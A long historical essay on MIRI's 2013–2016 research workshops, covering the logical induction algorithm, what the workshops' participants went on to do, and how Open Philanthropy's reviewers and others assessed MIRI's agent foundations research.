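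A third trader who could predict some of the digits in reasonable time would make money trading at 10 cents, and those trades would move the price on those days. The 10-cent price therefore holds only for digits that no efficient trader can predict. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the general version for any list of statements that a fast program can write down. If the statements are true with frequency p, and no efficient method, even one that looks at past prices, can pick out a part of the list where the frequency differs, then the price of the nth statement on day n approaches p.

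This answers much of the problem from December 2013. Suppose that a property holds in 90 per cent of cases and otherwise looks random. If a fast program can pick out the cases with short descriptions, they are just another part of the list, and their prices also approach 90 cents. However, the theorem only describes what happens eventually on an endless list. The workshop had asked about one particular n in one particular range, which the theorem does not cover.

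### What follows from the criterion

The authors collected 17 requirements that philosophers and mathematicians had proposed for reasoning of this kind. Two of these were that a program can run the algorithm and that no efficient trader can exploit it. The authors designed the algorithm to meet those two and proved that versions of ten others follow. Most of the proofs describe a trader who would grow rich if the algorithm failed to meet the requirement.

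The price of every sentence converges, for instance, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high forever. The final prices are coherent. If neither S nor its negation has a proof, the price of S does not fall to zero. A trader with $1 could spend 50 cents on shares of S when the price falls below 50 cents, 25 cents when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. If the price went to zero, the trader would keep gaining shares without spending more than $1 in total. Because S could not be ruled out, the possible winnings would have no limit.

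Logical inductors can also give a statement a high price long before it is proved. Suppose that a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, that it takes vastly longer to run on each new input, and that no single proof covers all inputs. Each case, "on input n the output is 0, 1 or 2", is provable, but only by running the program. After some point, the price of the nth case is close to $1 by day n, even if the run will finish long afterwards. "Logical Induction" compares this to the way the mathematician G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. The prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" also eventually add up to about $1, long before anyone knows which is correct.

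A logical inductor is a program, so sentences can refer to its prices. If the nth sentence in a list is equivalent to "this sentence's price on day n is below 80 cents", its price on day n approaches 80 cents as n grows. The price stays so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on. The 2012 theorem treats such sentences in much the same way, but its proof, unlike a logical inductor, gives no way to calculate the probabilities.

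"Logical Induction" also proves that logical inductors have a form of self-trust. Roughly, if we ask a logical inductor how likely a sentence S is, supposing that it will later give S a probability above 95 per cent, its answer is at least about 95 per cent. Löb's theorem rules out the corresponding principle for proofs in PA. The probabilistic version avoids this obstacle because it holds only approximately and treats "above 95 per cent" as a matter of degree near the boundary. The theorem covers a reasoner's trust in its own later beliefs. An agent deciding whether to build a successor must also predict what the successor will do, which the theorem does not address.

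Sawin's theorem, from the July 2013 workshop, explains why logical inductors, found three years later, fail one of the requirements. They are computable, coherent in the limit and never certain without proof, so they cannot also become certain of every true Π₁ statement, such as the consistency of PA. For any given length, they promptly become confident that no proof of that length leads to a contradiction. But the probability they assign to "PA is consistent" stays below 1 forever, because PA cannot prove it.

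Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues later described the same criterion briefly in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). They presented it as an answer to the philosophers' problem of how to model people who do not know everything that follows from their beliefs.

### No usable speed, and no sense of direction

MIRI's announcement described the algorithm as "computable (though inefficient)", and the inefficiency is extreme. To set one day's prices, the program tries one set of fractions after another and checks each against every combination of truth values for the sentences involved. With 100 sentences there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, and the combined trader will soon involve far more than 100 sentences.

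The guarantees are also about the long run, and "Logical Induction" describes its bounds on how long they take to hold as poor. One of its theorems shows that a logical inductor with every price on day 23 set to zero is still a logical inductor, because a finite number of bad days cannot give a trader unlimited winnings. The criterion therefore excludes no particular mistake on any particular day, and it does not help predict what a system will believe on a given day.

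The other large gap is that a logical inductor does not choose what to think about. The slow process publishes theorems in its own order, and the market prices whatever the traders bring. Someone who has to decide by Friday whether a bridge design is sound cannot make the algorithm concentrate on that question. In the discussion of Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield regretted that the paper offered so little on this, since mathematicians rely heavily on analogies when choosing what to explore. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the paper, replied that a logical inductor does pick up some analogies. If a fast program can write down two lists in which corresponding statements are usually both true or both false, the prices in one list come to reflect those in the other. The mathematician Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies could be written as matched lists. Benson-Tilsen agreed,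 but added that if mathematicians' creative leaps follow some fast procedure, one of the traders is already using it.

The authors called the algorithm a theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account of logical uncertainty. Its value lies in showing that a program can satisfy one simple condition, and that this condition implies many others that people had proposed separately.

### Where the idea came from

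Four of the paper's five authors attended MIRI workshops between 2013 and 2015. Critch attended in April and July 2013, Taylor in April 2013, and Garrabrant in May 2015, while Soares attended several from December 2013 onwards. The name of the fifth, Benson-Tilsen, first appears on MIRI's list in August 2016. The dates make it unlikely that the workshops produced logical induction.

Critch's slides are dated 6 August 2016, six days before that month's workshop began. They already include the criterion, the algorithm and most of the main properties, and refer to "Garrabrant inductors". The last workshop before it that MIRI devoted to logical uncertainty had ended a year earlier, and Garrabrant did not attend. The meetings in between covered decision theory, type theory and the subjects of the summer colloquium.

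The closest thing to an account of the discovery is a remark by Garrabrant's colleague Malo Bourgon in the MIRI session of October 2016. While explaining why he put little weight on researchers' recorded hours, Bourgon mentioned as a "fun fact" that Garrabrant came up with logical induction on his walk to work. The remark is second-hand and was made in passing, and the idea still had to be developed into a paper of more than a hundred pages. But it agrees with the slides' name for the inductors and with Soares, who also credited Garrabrant. It also implies that Garrabrant already had a job when he had the idea, and MIRI had hired him in 2015.

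Garrabrant and his co-authors say that they use Demski's framework, which predates the workshops on this subject. They also cite Sawin's theorem, which came from the workshops, to show which combinations of requirements are impossible. The December 2013 example had shown that a preference for simple sentences was not enough, although nothing directly connects it to the market idea. The Benford test, from Los Angeles, had already moved the question from single statements to infinite lists of them.

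Several important ideas behind logical induction came from people who took no part in MIRI's meetings. Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 that the bookmaker argument should be weakened for reasoners with limited powers. Scott Aaronson had argued that any answer to the problem of logical uncertainty should involve computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock used betting markets to build a learning algorithm in 2012, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe their results as extending that idea to every sentence in a formal language.

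So the workshops' direct mathematical contribution to logical induction was one impossibility theorem and one awkward example. Their indirect contribution may have been larger, if the May 2015 workshop led Garrabrant to MIRI, where he had colleagues who had been thinking about the problem since 2013. But he was already working on logical uncertainty in Los Angeles, and might have joined MIRI through the people he knew there without attending a workshop.

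## Whether mathematicians were drawn in

Garrabrant was already working on logical uncertainty in Los Angeles, so his case is weak evidence that the workshops drew mathematicians into the subject. Better evidence would be people who had no ties to MIRI when they first came and kept working on its problems afterwards. MIRI published figures on the 2013 participants, and we can trace some of them further through its lists of names.

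### Participants and applicants in 2013

According to MIRI, 15 of the 35 participants in its 2013 workshops had doctorates: nine in mathematics, four in computer science, one in cognitive science, and one jointly in philosophy and computer science. Three of the participants were women, and only three held a university post at assistant professor level or above. Most were graduate students, postdoctoral researchers or independent researchers. Muehlhauser described them as almost all under 30, with few publications.

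Not all nine of the people with doctorates in mathematics came to this research through the workshops. LaVictoire, a postdoctoral mathematician, had worked on cooperation between programs for about a year before he attended a workshop. The count leaves out mathematicians who were still graduate students, such as Sawin, who proved one of the year's main results.

MIRI put an application form online in June 2013. By the end of the year it had received 227 applications, not counting spam or applications from people who clearly could not do mathematical research, and was still processing 47 of them. It judged 60 applicants promising, and 23 of these attended a workshop that year. About half of the 23 had had little or no earlier contact with MIRI.

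MIRI's participant lists also contain 23 people who first attended between July and December 2013. If these are the same 23, MIRI counted Dai and Drescher as applicants, although both had attended its decision theory meeting in 2010. The figure would then include people MIRI already knew well and had probably invited.

MIRI received more than 30 applications a month for workshops with room for about ten people, and first-time participants gave the week a median score of 8.5 out of 10. But people can want to attend a workshop, and enjoy it, without wanting to spend years on the problems. Similarly, MIRI's page of recommended courses had more visitors in 2013 than its donations page, but only about a dozen people contacted MIRI about it.

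### Ties to MIRI before the first workshop

An outsider here is someone who had neither worked with MIRI nor been active in its online discussions before first attending. MIRI's lists give only names and affiliations, which can make people look more like outsiders than they were. For example, Nick Hay is listed in June 2015 as a researcher from UC Berkeley, but he had worked with Yudkowsky on Friendly AI in the summer of 2006.

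Sam Eisenstat is listed at a May 2015 workshop under his employer, Twitter. Three months earlier, he had described a local MIRIx workshop in *MIRIxUW workshop report* (Eisenstat, 2015), where he and three others discussed work by Fallenstein, Christiano and Demski. Quinn Maurmann, who attended a workshop later that May, seems to have written *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, since the blog's address is "qmaurmann". If so, Maurmann had first read the draft on truth and probability in 2013.

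Pseudonyms make the check even harder. Soares wrote on LessWrong as So8res, and other participants may have spent years there under names that nobody has connected with them, so any count of outsiders is likely to be too high.

Most of the people MIRI hired already had some connection to it. Fallenstein and LaVictoire had been active online, Eisenstat had run a local workshop, and Soares had studied from MIRI's reading list. MIRI's *Research Updates* (2014) announced two new Friendly AI researchers that March, presumably Fallenstein and Soares. It is less clear whether Critch and Jessica Taylor had earlier ties. Both first attended a workshop in April 2013, before the application form existed, so MIRI must have found them another way.

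### What fourteen newcomers did next

Fourteen other newcomers are a better test, because they came from universities and had careers outside MIRI. The table gives their affiliations when they first attended.

| Name | Affiliation | Workshops | Visible later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Baez | UC Riverside | Dec 2013 | Blog posts and comments |
| Will Sawin | Princeton | July, Dec 2013 | Paper with Demski |
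| Jeremy Hahn | Harvard | Dec 2013 | None after his workshop report |
| Nate Ackerman | Harvard | Dec 2013 | None |
| Cameron Freer | MIT | Sept, Dec 2013; Aug, Dec 2016 | More workshops |
| Kenny Easwaran | USC | Sept 2013 | None clearly connected |
| Gregory Wheeler | LMU Munich | Nov, Dec 2013 | None clearly connected |
| Catrin Campbell-Moore | LMU Munich | Nov 2013 | Dissertation and papers on self-referential probability |
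| Ilya Shpitser | Southampton | Sept 2013 | None |
| Jacob Hilton | Oxford | Nov 2013; May 2015 | AI safety |
| Jan Leike | Freiburg | Nov 2013; June 2015 | Papers on reflective oracles; AI safety |
| Ramana Kumar | Cambridge | Nov 2013; Apr 2016 | Paper with Fallenstein; AI safety |
| Victoria Krakovna | Harvard | June 2015; Aug 2016 | AI safety |
| Owain Evans | MIT | Aug 2015 | AI safety |

If we count each person once, the result is:

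- **Joined MIRI:** none.
- **Published on its problems from elsewhere:** four (Sawin, Campbell-Moore, Leike and Kumar).
- **Did other AI safety work:** three (Hilton, Krakovna and Evans).
- **No visible further research on either:** seven (Baez, Hahn, Ackerman, Freer, Easwaran, Wheeler and Shpitser).

Leike and Kumar also belong in the AI safety group. They and Krakovna helped write "Specification gaming", a 2020 article from the AI company DeepMind about systems that meet their stated objective without doing what their designers wanted. Hilton and Evans wrote "TruthfulQA" (2021) with Stephanie Lin. It tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions. Neither continues MIRI's research on logic, although both concern problems that MIRI cared about.

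Several of these classifications are uncertain. Freer came to four workshops, two of them on machine learning and safety, so he clearly stayed interested. Easwaran and Wheeler are philosophers who already worked on probability or decision-making, so a later paper on either subject would not show that a workshop had influenced them. Krakovna had helped found the Future of Life Institute before she first attended, so she was already involved in the cause even if she was new to MIRI's workshops.

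Campbell-Moore's work is close to MIRI's but seems to have started independently. In her doctoral thesis, *Self-Referential Probability* (2016), she credits the original idea to her supervisor, Hannes Leitgeb, who had published on the subject in 2012. In the preface, she thanks colleagues in Munich and Buenos Aires and audiences in many other cities but does not mention MIRI.

The thesis discusses the result of the November 2012 workshop. Christiano's group allowed small errors, while Campbell-Moore uses a separate notion of truth to restate the rule that an agent knows its own probabilities. MIRI's work gave her a rival solution to consider, but she probably did not get her topic from the workshop.

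Leike and Kumar are the strongest examples of outsiders who took up MIRI's problems. Both first attended a workshop at Oxford in November 2013 and later published with MIRI researchers. The workshops introduced Leike and Kumar to possible co-authors, or at least gave the two more time with them, but may not have sparked their interest in the subjects of those papers.

Both are computer scientists, and Campbell-Moore is a philosopher. Sawin is the only one of the four who is a mathematician by profession, and his visible contributions all date from 2013. MIRI had hoped that mathematicians would work on its problems whether or not they shared its concerns about AI. Sawin's theorem showed that a mathematician could make a real contribution in a week, but he did not take up the subject as a research area.

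The introductory workshops of 2015 reached more new people, but few of them returned to work on agent foundations. Of that summer's 35 new guests, nine appear again in MIRI's lists by July 2018. Five came back only for workshops on machine learning and safety, and two only for the type theory workshop. The other two, Eisenstat and Garrabrant, returned for agent foundations, and MIRI hired both. These figures may understate interest, since most workshops were by invitation and the lists for the 2016 colloquium name institutions instead of people.

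### Baez as participant and publicist

Baez was the best-known mathematician to take part in a 2013 workshop, but he was not a complete outsider, having interviewed Yudkowsky at length for his online column before the workshops began. When a LessWrong reader hoped Baez would explain why he was more concerned about global warming than about AI, he replied that he had been trying to draw out Yudkowsky's views and had not yet set out his own. He also commented on the early draft about truth and probability in 2013.

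After the December 2013 workshop, Baez wrote an introduction to its themes on his blog, Azimuth, which MIRI recommended reading before the workshop's technical reports. At least one other blogger learned of the subject this way and linked to Baez's account in the post *Logic, Probability, Reflection, and more* (2014). That blogger had followed Baez's column, which began in the early 1990s, so Baez brought MIRI some readers who might not otherwise have heard of it. MIRI also interviewed him about research tactics in early 2014.

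None of this was research on MIRI's problems. Baez spent a week at the workshop and gave a clear public explanation, which was valuable to MIRI because its own writing often put researchers off. His involvement did not lead to a paper or a second workshop.

### The n-Category Café, 2016

Baez commented on the subject again in September 2016, when Qiaochu Yuan introduced logical induction on the n-Category Café, a group blog about mathematics, physics and philosophy. Yuan had attended three MIRI workshops, so this was partly an indirect result of them. He hoped the ideas would "get more attention from the mathematical community".

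The post received 25 comments in eight days. Five came from Yuan and two of the paper's authors, Benson-Tilsen and Soares. The other 20 came from Baez and 11 people whose names are not on MIRI's lists. Corfield and Shulman wrote 10 of those 20, including their side of the exchange with Benson-Tilsen about analogies.

Most of the visitors connected logical induction to something they already knew. Corfield, who had written a book chapter about degrees of belief in mathematics, gave an example of how they can change without any new observation. Suppose you have derived a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its top cut off, and you are 50 per cent sure it is right. A friend then points out that the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring when the height is zero.

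You already knew the area of a ring, and now you have learned that your formula agrees with it. A correct formula is certain to pass this test. If you thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the formula was wrong but would pass anyway, your confidence should rise from 50 per cent to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83 per cent. This is a change in logical uncertainty, a subject Corfield had reached from the philosophy of mathematics rather than from AI.

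Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, mentioned another approach, the computer scientist Boaz Barak's suggestion of modelling logical uncertainty with a "Bayesian" version of complexity theory, but noted that nobody had yet made much of it rigorous. Baez said he had nothing to contribute "except a buzzphrase", which was bounded rationality, the study of agents for whom reasoning takes time and resources. He suspected that it would matter for a theory of probability in mathematics, and that such a theory would matter for AI that does mathematics. He recommended reading economists' work on the idea and added that the economists might need mathematicians' help.

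Soares replied with a reading list and three research questions: how game theory changes for agents with limited reasoning, how an agent should choose which calculations to run, and how it should evaluate actions that its own program will not take. In the same comment, the last in the discussion, he asked which directions Baez would like the work to take.

The exchange shows that professional mathematicians found logical induction interesting enough to discuss in public, though commenting on a blog takes little effort. Some had not looked at the details; Shulman, for example, said early on that he had not read how the algorithm worked. None of the visitors said they planned to work on it, but someone who did start might not have announced it there.

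MIRI also took the result directly to mathematicians when Critch (2016) presented it that November at the University of Pennsylvania's Logic and Computation Seminar. His abstract opens by asking how to assign probabilities to conjectures before anyone has proved or disproved them, a question mathematicians can take up without any prior interest in AI.

### Muehlhauser's explanations

Muehlhauser's lessons from 2013 suggest three explanations for the shortage of independent work after the workshops.

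Participants' inexperience may explain why they took so long to write up results. Muehlhauser thought that more experienced researchers would know more related results and formal tools, choose better research tactics, and write better for peer review. But inexperience does not explain well who kept working on MIRI's problems. Sawin, Campbell-Moore, Leike and Kumar, who did, were all graduate students when they first attended, whereas Baez, Easwaran and Wheeler had established careers and left no clear trace of later research on those problems. The numbers are small, but the difference makes sense because students are often still choosing a subject and established researchers usually have one already.

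**The work was hard to understand.** Researchers had often complained to Muehlhauser about this, and some evidence supports this explanation. Campbell-Moore and Nik Weaver both responded to MIRI's ideas after it had released a substantial draft, while someone who wanted to build on the July or September 2013 workshops had much less to read. But clearer writing was not enough on its own. By 2016 MIRI had a full paper on logical induction, with precise definitions and proofs, and Yuan had written a short introduction for mathematicians. Readers at the Café were interested but showed no sign of starting research.

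The participants did not share MIRI's motivation. Muehlhauser credited most of the progress to people who did share it, but he also thought that much of the work could interest people who did not care about AI. Together, these beliefs imply that MIRI could attract mathematicians with the mathematics alone and still get little of what it wanted from them.

Campbell-Moore's thesis fits this explanation. She worked for years on a question very close to MIRI's, but she was interested in paradoxes and rational belief, not in agents that rewrite themselves. The later careers of Leike and Kumar fit it too, though the work might have led to their concern about AI safety rather than the reverse. Sawin is a partial exception, because his theorem was useful to MIRI whatever his motives. The explanation is hard to test fairly because MIRI decided what counted as progress on Friendly AI, and people who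 shared its aims were more likely to produce what it was looking for.

Some people may have thought these were the wrong problems. Steinhardt attended the April 2013 workshop, but by October he was among the critics of MIRI's logical approach. More experience or clearer papers might not have changed his mind.

Academics may also have lacked the time. Muehlhauser complained that universities burden their best researchers with teaching, grant applications and administration, which he thought gave an independent institute like MIRI an advantage. Those duties would also have made it hard for visiting academics to keep working on MIRI's problems after they went home.

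### Whether the participants were already interested

The selection process probably meant that the workshops mostly gathered people who would have taken an interest anyway. Applicants had to find MIRI's form, and in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) Muehlhauser described MIRI as reaching out to technical people who might want to come. Some participants were already doing related research. Bas Steunebrink, who attended the Oxford workshop, had published with Schmidhuber on self-improving systems in 2012.

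The objection does not apply to everyone, because MIRI had little or no prior contact with about half of its 23 successful applicants. The workshops could also have affected people who were already interested. Kumar might have cared about self-verifying systems anyway, but he would have been less likely to write a paper with Fallenstein if they had never met.

The fairest comparison would be with the other 37 promising applicants, who did not attend in 2013. They had also found MIRI, and MIRI had judged them capable. If as many of them as of the attendees went on to work on these problems, the workshops probably made little difference to people's careers. MIRI's review does not name them or describe what they did next.

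## How outside reviewers and MIRI itself judged the research

The workshops' effect on people's careers matters less if the research was not worth doing. People who judged the research used three standards and often mixed them, though a result can meet one and fail the other two. The mathematical standard is whether a result is correct, new and hard to prove. The academic standard is whether conferences and journals accept it and other researchers build on it. The practical standard is whether it helps anyone make an AI system safe.

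### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy, which staff from GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures then ran together, made the most thorough outside assessment. In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered a grant of about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers. Its staff found MIRI's work unusually hard to assess, so they asked for five noteworthy results from the previous 18 months. MIRI sent Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on reflection in the HOL proof assistant and four pieces of work on logical uncertainty: "Inductive Coherence", "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy, and logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up.

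Four technical advisers (Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Christopher Olah) divided up the four written papers so that two advisers read each paper. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. MIRI wanted to keep logical induction confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, reviewed it. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

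The advisers already knew MIRI. Christiano had worked on several of its results, and Steinhardt and Amodei were two of the critics from October 2013. They understood MIRI's motives better than the professors did, but they also had prior opinions about its work.

The review left out all the theorems from the 2012 and 2013 workshops. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, to see what an additional researcher might contribute, and did not want Christiano to judge his own collaborations. The review also left out the paper on the grain of truth problem, the only one MIRI had offered that was written for academic publication, according to a comment by Bensinger on MIRI's 2016 fundraising post. The verdict therefore applies to the research programme that the workshops served, but only indirectly to the workshops' best-known results.

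Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on its agent foundations agenda, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It called the second conclusion particularly tentative. According to its staff's summary, the advisers thought the five results were about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Even a commenter who found the review damning thought this comparison was unfair, because the five results were only some of MIRI's work.

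In August 2016 Open Philanthropy nevertheless awarded MIRI $500,000 for one year. Open Philanthropy's staff were unsure of their assessment and hoped the grant would increase the number and variety of people working on AI risk. They also wanted to recognise MIRI's early work in explaining the problem of giving AI systems the right goals. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

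### Correctness, novelty and difficulty

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine of the reviews. The HOL paper did best. Its outside reviewer thought it was the first demonstration in a general-purpose proof assistant of programs checking proofs about proof-checking programs, to any chosen depth. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world could have started such a project immediately. However, Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet tried their method on a program that updates itself.

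Reviewers thought "Inductive Coherence" seemed correct, but it did not excite them. One asked why its conditions on probabilities were the right ones and objected that the algorithm's running time grows doubly exponentially. A program that needs 2^(2ⁿ) steps needs more than 10³⁰⁰ when n is 10. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, replied that no program can carry out the older ideal methods, so even an impractically slow algorithm was progress.

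The paper on delays concerned predictions whose outcomes take longer and longer to become known. One reviewer found gaps in its main proof but suspected that considerable effort could repair them. Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor published clarifications. The reviewer also asked why the paper had not used a standard method that gives more weight to forecasters with better records. Soares answered that the paper included an example designed to make that method fail. In the example, whenever a fair coin came up heads, the method would end that run almost certain of heads.

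The reviewers also disagreed about how hard the result was. One thought a competent graduate student could derive it in a day or two. The reviewer who had found the gaps estimated a couple of weeks for an expert, and a month or two to write a correct proof.

Soares had sent Open Philanthropy his forecasts of the outside reviews in advance. The table gives his probabilities that a review would be bad, middling or good.

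| Paper | Bad | Middling | Good | Main response from outside reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOL paper | 25% | 65% | 10% | An important milestone, not yet applied |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Sound but of doubtful interest |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 35% | 57% | 8% | Little new, and gaps in the proof |

He was right to expect a cool reception for the two papers on logical uncertainty. But he had thought a good review of the HOL paper unlikely, and had said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. His forecasts still show that MIRI had its explanation for poor reviews before it received them.

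MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative" but reported that the two papers had led directly to logical induction. Soares agreed that neither paper was compelling alone. One paper's method respected logical relations between statements, while the other's learned statistical patterns, and the obvious ways of doing each were incompatible. Trying to combine the two produced logical induction, which was a stronger result.

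If this account is right, it is evidence against one reviewer's prediction that the methods in the second paper would not lead to significant future work. It does not show that the reviewers had underrated the paper's mathematics. One adviser had noticed that MIRI was struggling to reconcile two kinds of good reasoning, and could imagine this problem becoming more exciting than "Inductive Coherence" itself.

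Yudkowsky rejected difficulty as a measure of progress. In comments written before the reviews, he argued that a complicated proof usually meant MIRI was still confused about the subject. He thought the ideas eventually used in a safe AI would probably have simple cores that took about three paragraphs to explain, and that reviewers would think they could have found them too. He may be right, but this gives outsiders little way to tell a deep simple idea from a shallow one.

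The workshop theorems have held up reasonably well as mathematics. The papers on truth and on cooperation needed corrections, but their main results still hold. Only the later solution to the grain of truth problem needed much more correction.

### Reception by academics

Some work connected with the workshops passed academic review. The HOL paper appeared at a conference on interactive theorem proving, and the grain of truth paper appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, a leading venue in the field. An early workshop result on cooperation appeared at a conference workshop, and in October 2013 Christiano was turning another early result, on truth and probability, into a journal article.

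The technical agenda influenced other people's research plans too. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, from the Future of Life Institute, lists among its contributions MIRI's agenda and a MIRIx workshop in Oxford that analysed and expanded on it. This shows that people outside MIRI used the work of one of the local workshops, though contributing to a list of questions is a much smaller achievement than having one's answers accepted.

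In MIRI's online session of October 2016, Bensinger suggested that people without the mathematics to judge the papers should look for many separate kinds of indirect evidence. He gave examples on both sides, including that Scott Aaronson considered logical induction important and that no leading decision theorist had publicly endorsed MIRI's work on decision theory. Open Philanthropy's advisers did not think that logical uncertainty, decision theory or Vingean reflection was likely to matter for safety.

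Publication was not MIRI's main aim. Bensinger argued that a nonprofit could work on problems that did not suit academic careers, and that recreating the pressure to publish would be pointless. That explains MIRI's short list of publications, but not why specialists who read the papers were often unimpressed. Open Philanthropy partly blamed MIRI's idiosyncratic and undiplomatic communication for the poor reception, believing it had made some AI researchers more dismissive of the whole problem.

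After talking to a few philosophers who had studied MIRI's decision theory, Dewey believed it was a very significant advance for philosophy. He blamed its lack of support among professional philosophers on social factors and poor communication, so he had a reason not to treat a lack of academic support as decisive. He did not apply this explanation to the rest of MIRI's research, because the computer scientists had described the papers accurately and praised the one they thought was good. Their judgements seemed to be based on understanding the work rather than on dislike of MIRI.

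### Usefulness for safety

The main disagreements about safety had already emerged in the October 2013 conversation. Amodei described a statistically trained visual system, useful in planes and robots, that Google might sell, and asked whether it could be part of a Friendly AI. According to MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky answered that he would be happy to use a well-understood learning algorithm that only informed the system's beliefs, but that he became nervous when a component chose policies, especially policies for rewriting the system itself.

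So Yudkowsky wanted a proof only about the part that controls self-modification, not about every component. This makes MIRI's position easier to defend, but it assumes that an advanced AI will have such a part and that the part will be separate enough from the rest to prove things about it. Steinhardt doubted this kind of assumption. He pointed out that no small core of the human brain makes all its decisions, and that when the brain loses a part, the rest keeps working.

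They also disagreed about goals. Yudkowsky expected only about 10 per cent of the work to go into the rule from which an AI gets its goals, and the rest into making sure that this rule kept working as the AI improved itself. This helps to explain why so many workshops dealt with the Löbian obstacle.

Steinhardt asked why an AI's goals should be more fragile than its beliefs if it works out both from evidence. Yudkowsky replied that observations can correct mistaken beliefs. If a fault makes an AI believe that things fall upwards, its predictions fail and its undamaged parts can detect the error, but if a fault changes a tenth of its goals, no observation contradicts the change.

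Steinhardt thought companies would have good reasons to solve the problem of specifying goals before anyone built a superhuman AI. When Yudkowsky asked who was working on it, Steinhardt did not know of anyone, and Yudkowsky expected the same to be true in 30 years. By 2016 Stuart Russell's group at UC Berkeley was interested in how AI systems can learn people's values. This was only part of the problem Yudkowsky had in mind, but other researchers had moved closer to it much sooner than he expected.

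In the advisers' reviews three years later, one adviser thought the HOL paper was the most impressive MIRI work they knew, but still rated it less promising than usual for safety. This adviser expected advanced AI to rely on rules of thumb rather than proofs, and added that an AI that did rely on proofs could be given enough extra axioms to approve some large, fixed number of successors. Soares replied that adding axioms would treat only the symptom. He said MIRI was not planning to build such agents, but was using their failures to find out what was missing from existing theories of reasoning.

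Another adviser objected that "Inductive Coherence" describes only what a system will eventually do. With limited computing resources, a system that meets the paper's conditions might still be certain of something false, while one that misses a pattern can be safe if it estimates its uncertainty accurately. The adviser preferred research like the work on Q-learning, a common method for training AI systems by reward. Q-learning tends to overestimate how good a situation is, and a later version fixed this and improved the performance of real systems.

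Soares thought this was good work but expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI. He also agreed that practical AI systems would almost certainly not be based on logic. MIRI used logic because logic already had exact tools for describing statements such as "this program outputs 7". He thought the real disagreement was over whether advanced AI could be made safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, which he considered very hard, and whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first, which he believed it could.

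### Dewey's probabilities

In 2017, Dewey tried to assess MIRI's work on "highly reliable agent design" quantitatively. The goal of this work is a complete and principled account of how an ideal agent should reason and decide. It covers most of the workshops' subjects, including decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection.

He started by assuming a roughly 25 per cent chance that such an account would apply to early advanced AI systems. He had found no case of anyone using a complete set of axioms to design a real AI system or fix its faults. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power, had existed for years without becoming useful in this way, although two accomplished researchers told him it had inspired them.

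He put the chance that the research would significantly help to make AI safe at about 20 per cent, assuming it became highly developed and people did little other safety work. He had lowered this estimate partly because few AI researchers strongly supported the research. He then halved it to 10 per cent to allow for other approaches.

He preferred training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve, and was about 75 per cent confident that research of this sort was more promising. A disastrous decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people had endorsed, and the system could ask for help in unfamiliar situations. He admitted that his arguments were loose and that little work had been done on the approach.

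Soares accepted much of Dewey's summary of MIRI's case but explained the danger differently. He compared it to the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. The choice seemed minor, but it was still causing security flaws decades later. Soares wanted to find comparable mistakes in the design of AI before people built on them.

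Dewey thought MIRI was already about the right size to keep testing whether its approach could work. He reasoned that few other people would do this research, and that a 10 per cent chance of significant help was worth some money. His figures were personal judgements, and he expected some parts of his assessment to prove mistaken. They are still more informative than a general expression of doubt, because critics and supporters can see which step they would have to dispute.

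### What logical induction changed

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a much larger grant, $3.75 million over three years. It had received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and generally regarded in the field as outstanding. It had not previously found anyone as qualified who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It was also less worried that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because it had by then funded several other groups.

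The new grant was $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the 2016 grant and not far below the amount Open Philanthropy had earlier refused. One critic lost a $1,000 bet with Carl Shulman over whether the next review would judge MIRI's research more favourably.

But most of the advisers' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical. It had, however, become more convinced that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of turning out to be extremely valuable, which is compatible with Dewey's 10 per cent. One expert's praise mainly strengthened the case that the mathematics was good, and Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for a small chance that it would also matter for safety.

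Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records a further grant of $2,652,500 over two years, awarded in February 2019. According to Good Ventures, the planned activities included workshops for computer scientists, a summer fellows programme and internships. MIRI's list of research workshops ends in July 2018, but MIRI still saw small meetings as a way to find and train people.

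### MIRI's tests of its own work

Soares said in 2016 that he would think MIRI less important if academia and industry turned out to be doing all the necessary kinds of safety research. He might also leave if he learned that MIRI's research path was doomed and that its staff's skills were not worth using elsewhere. His ambitious target was to have, by 2020, a version of AIXI that could reason about itself as part of the world, and he considered logical induction a promising step towards it.

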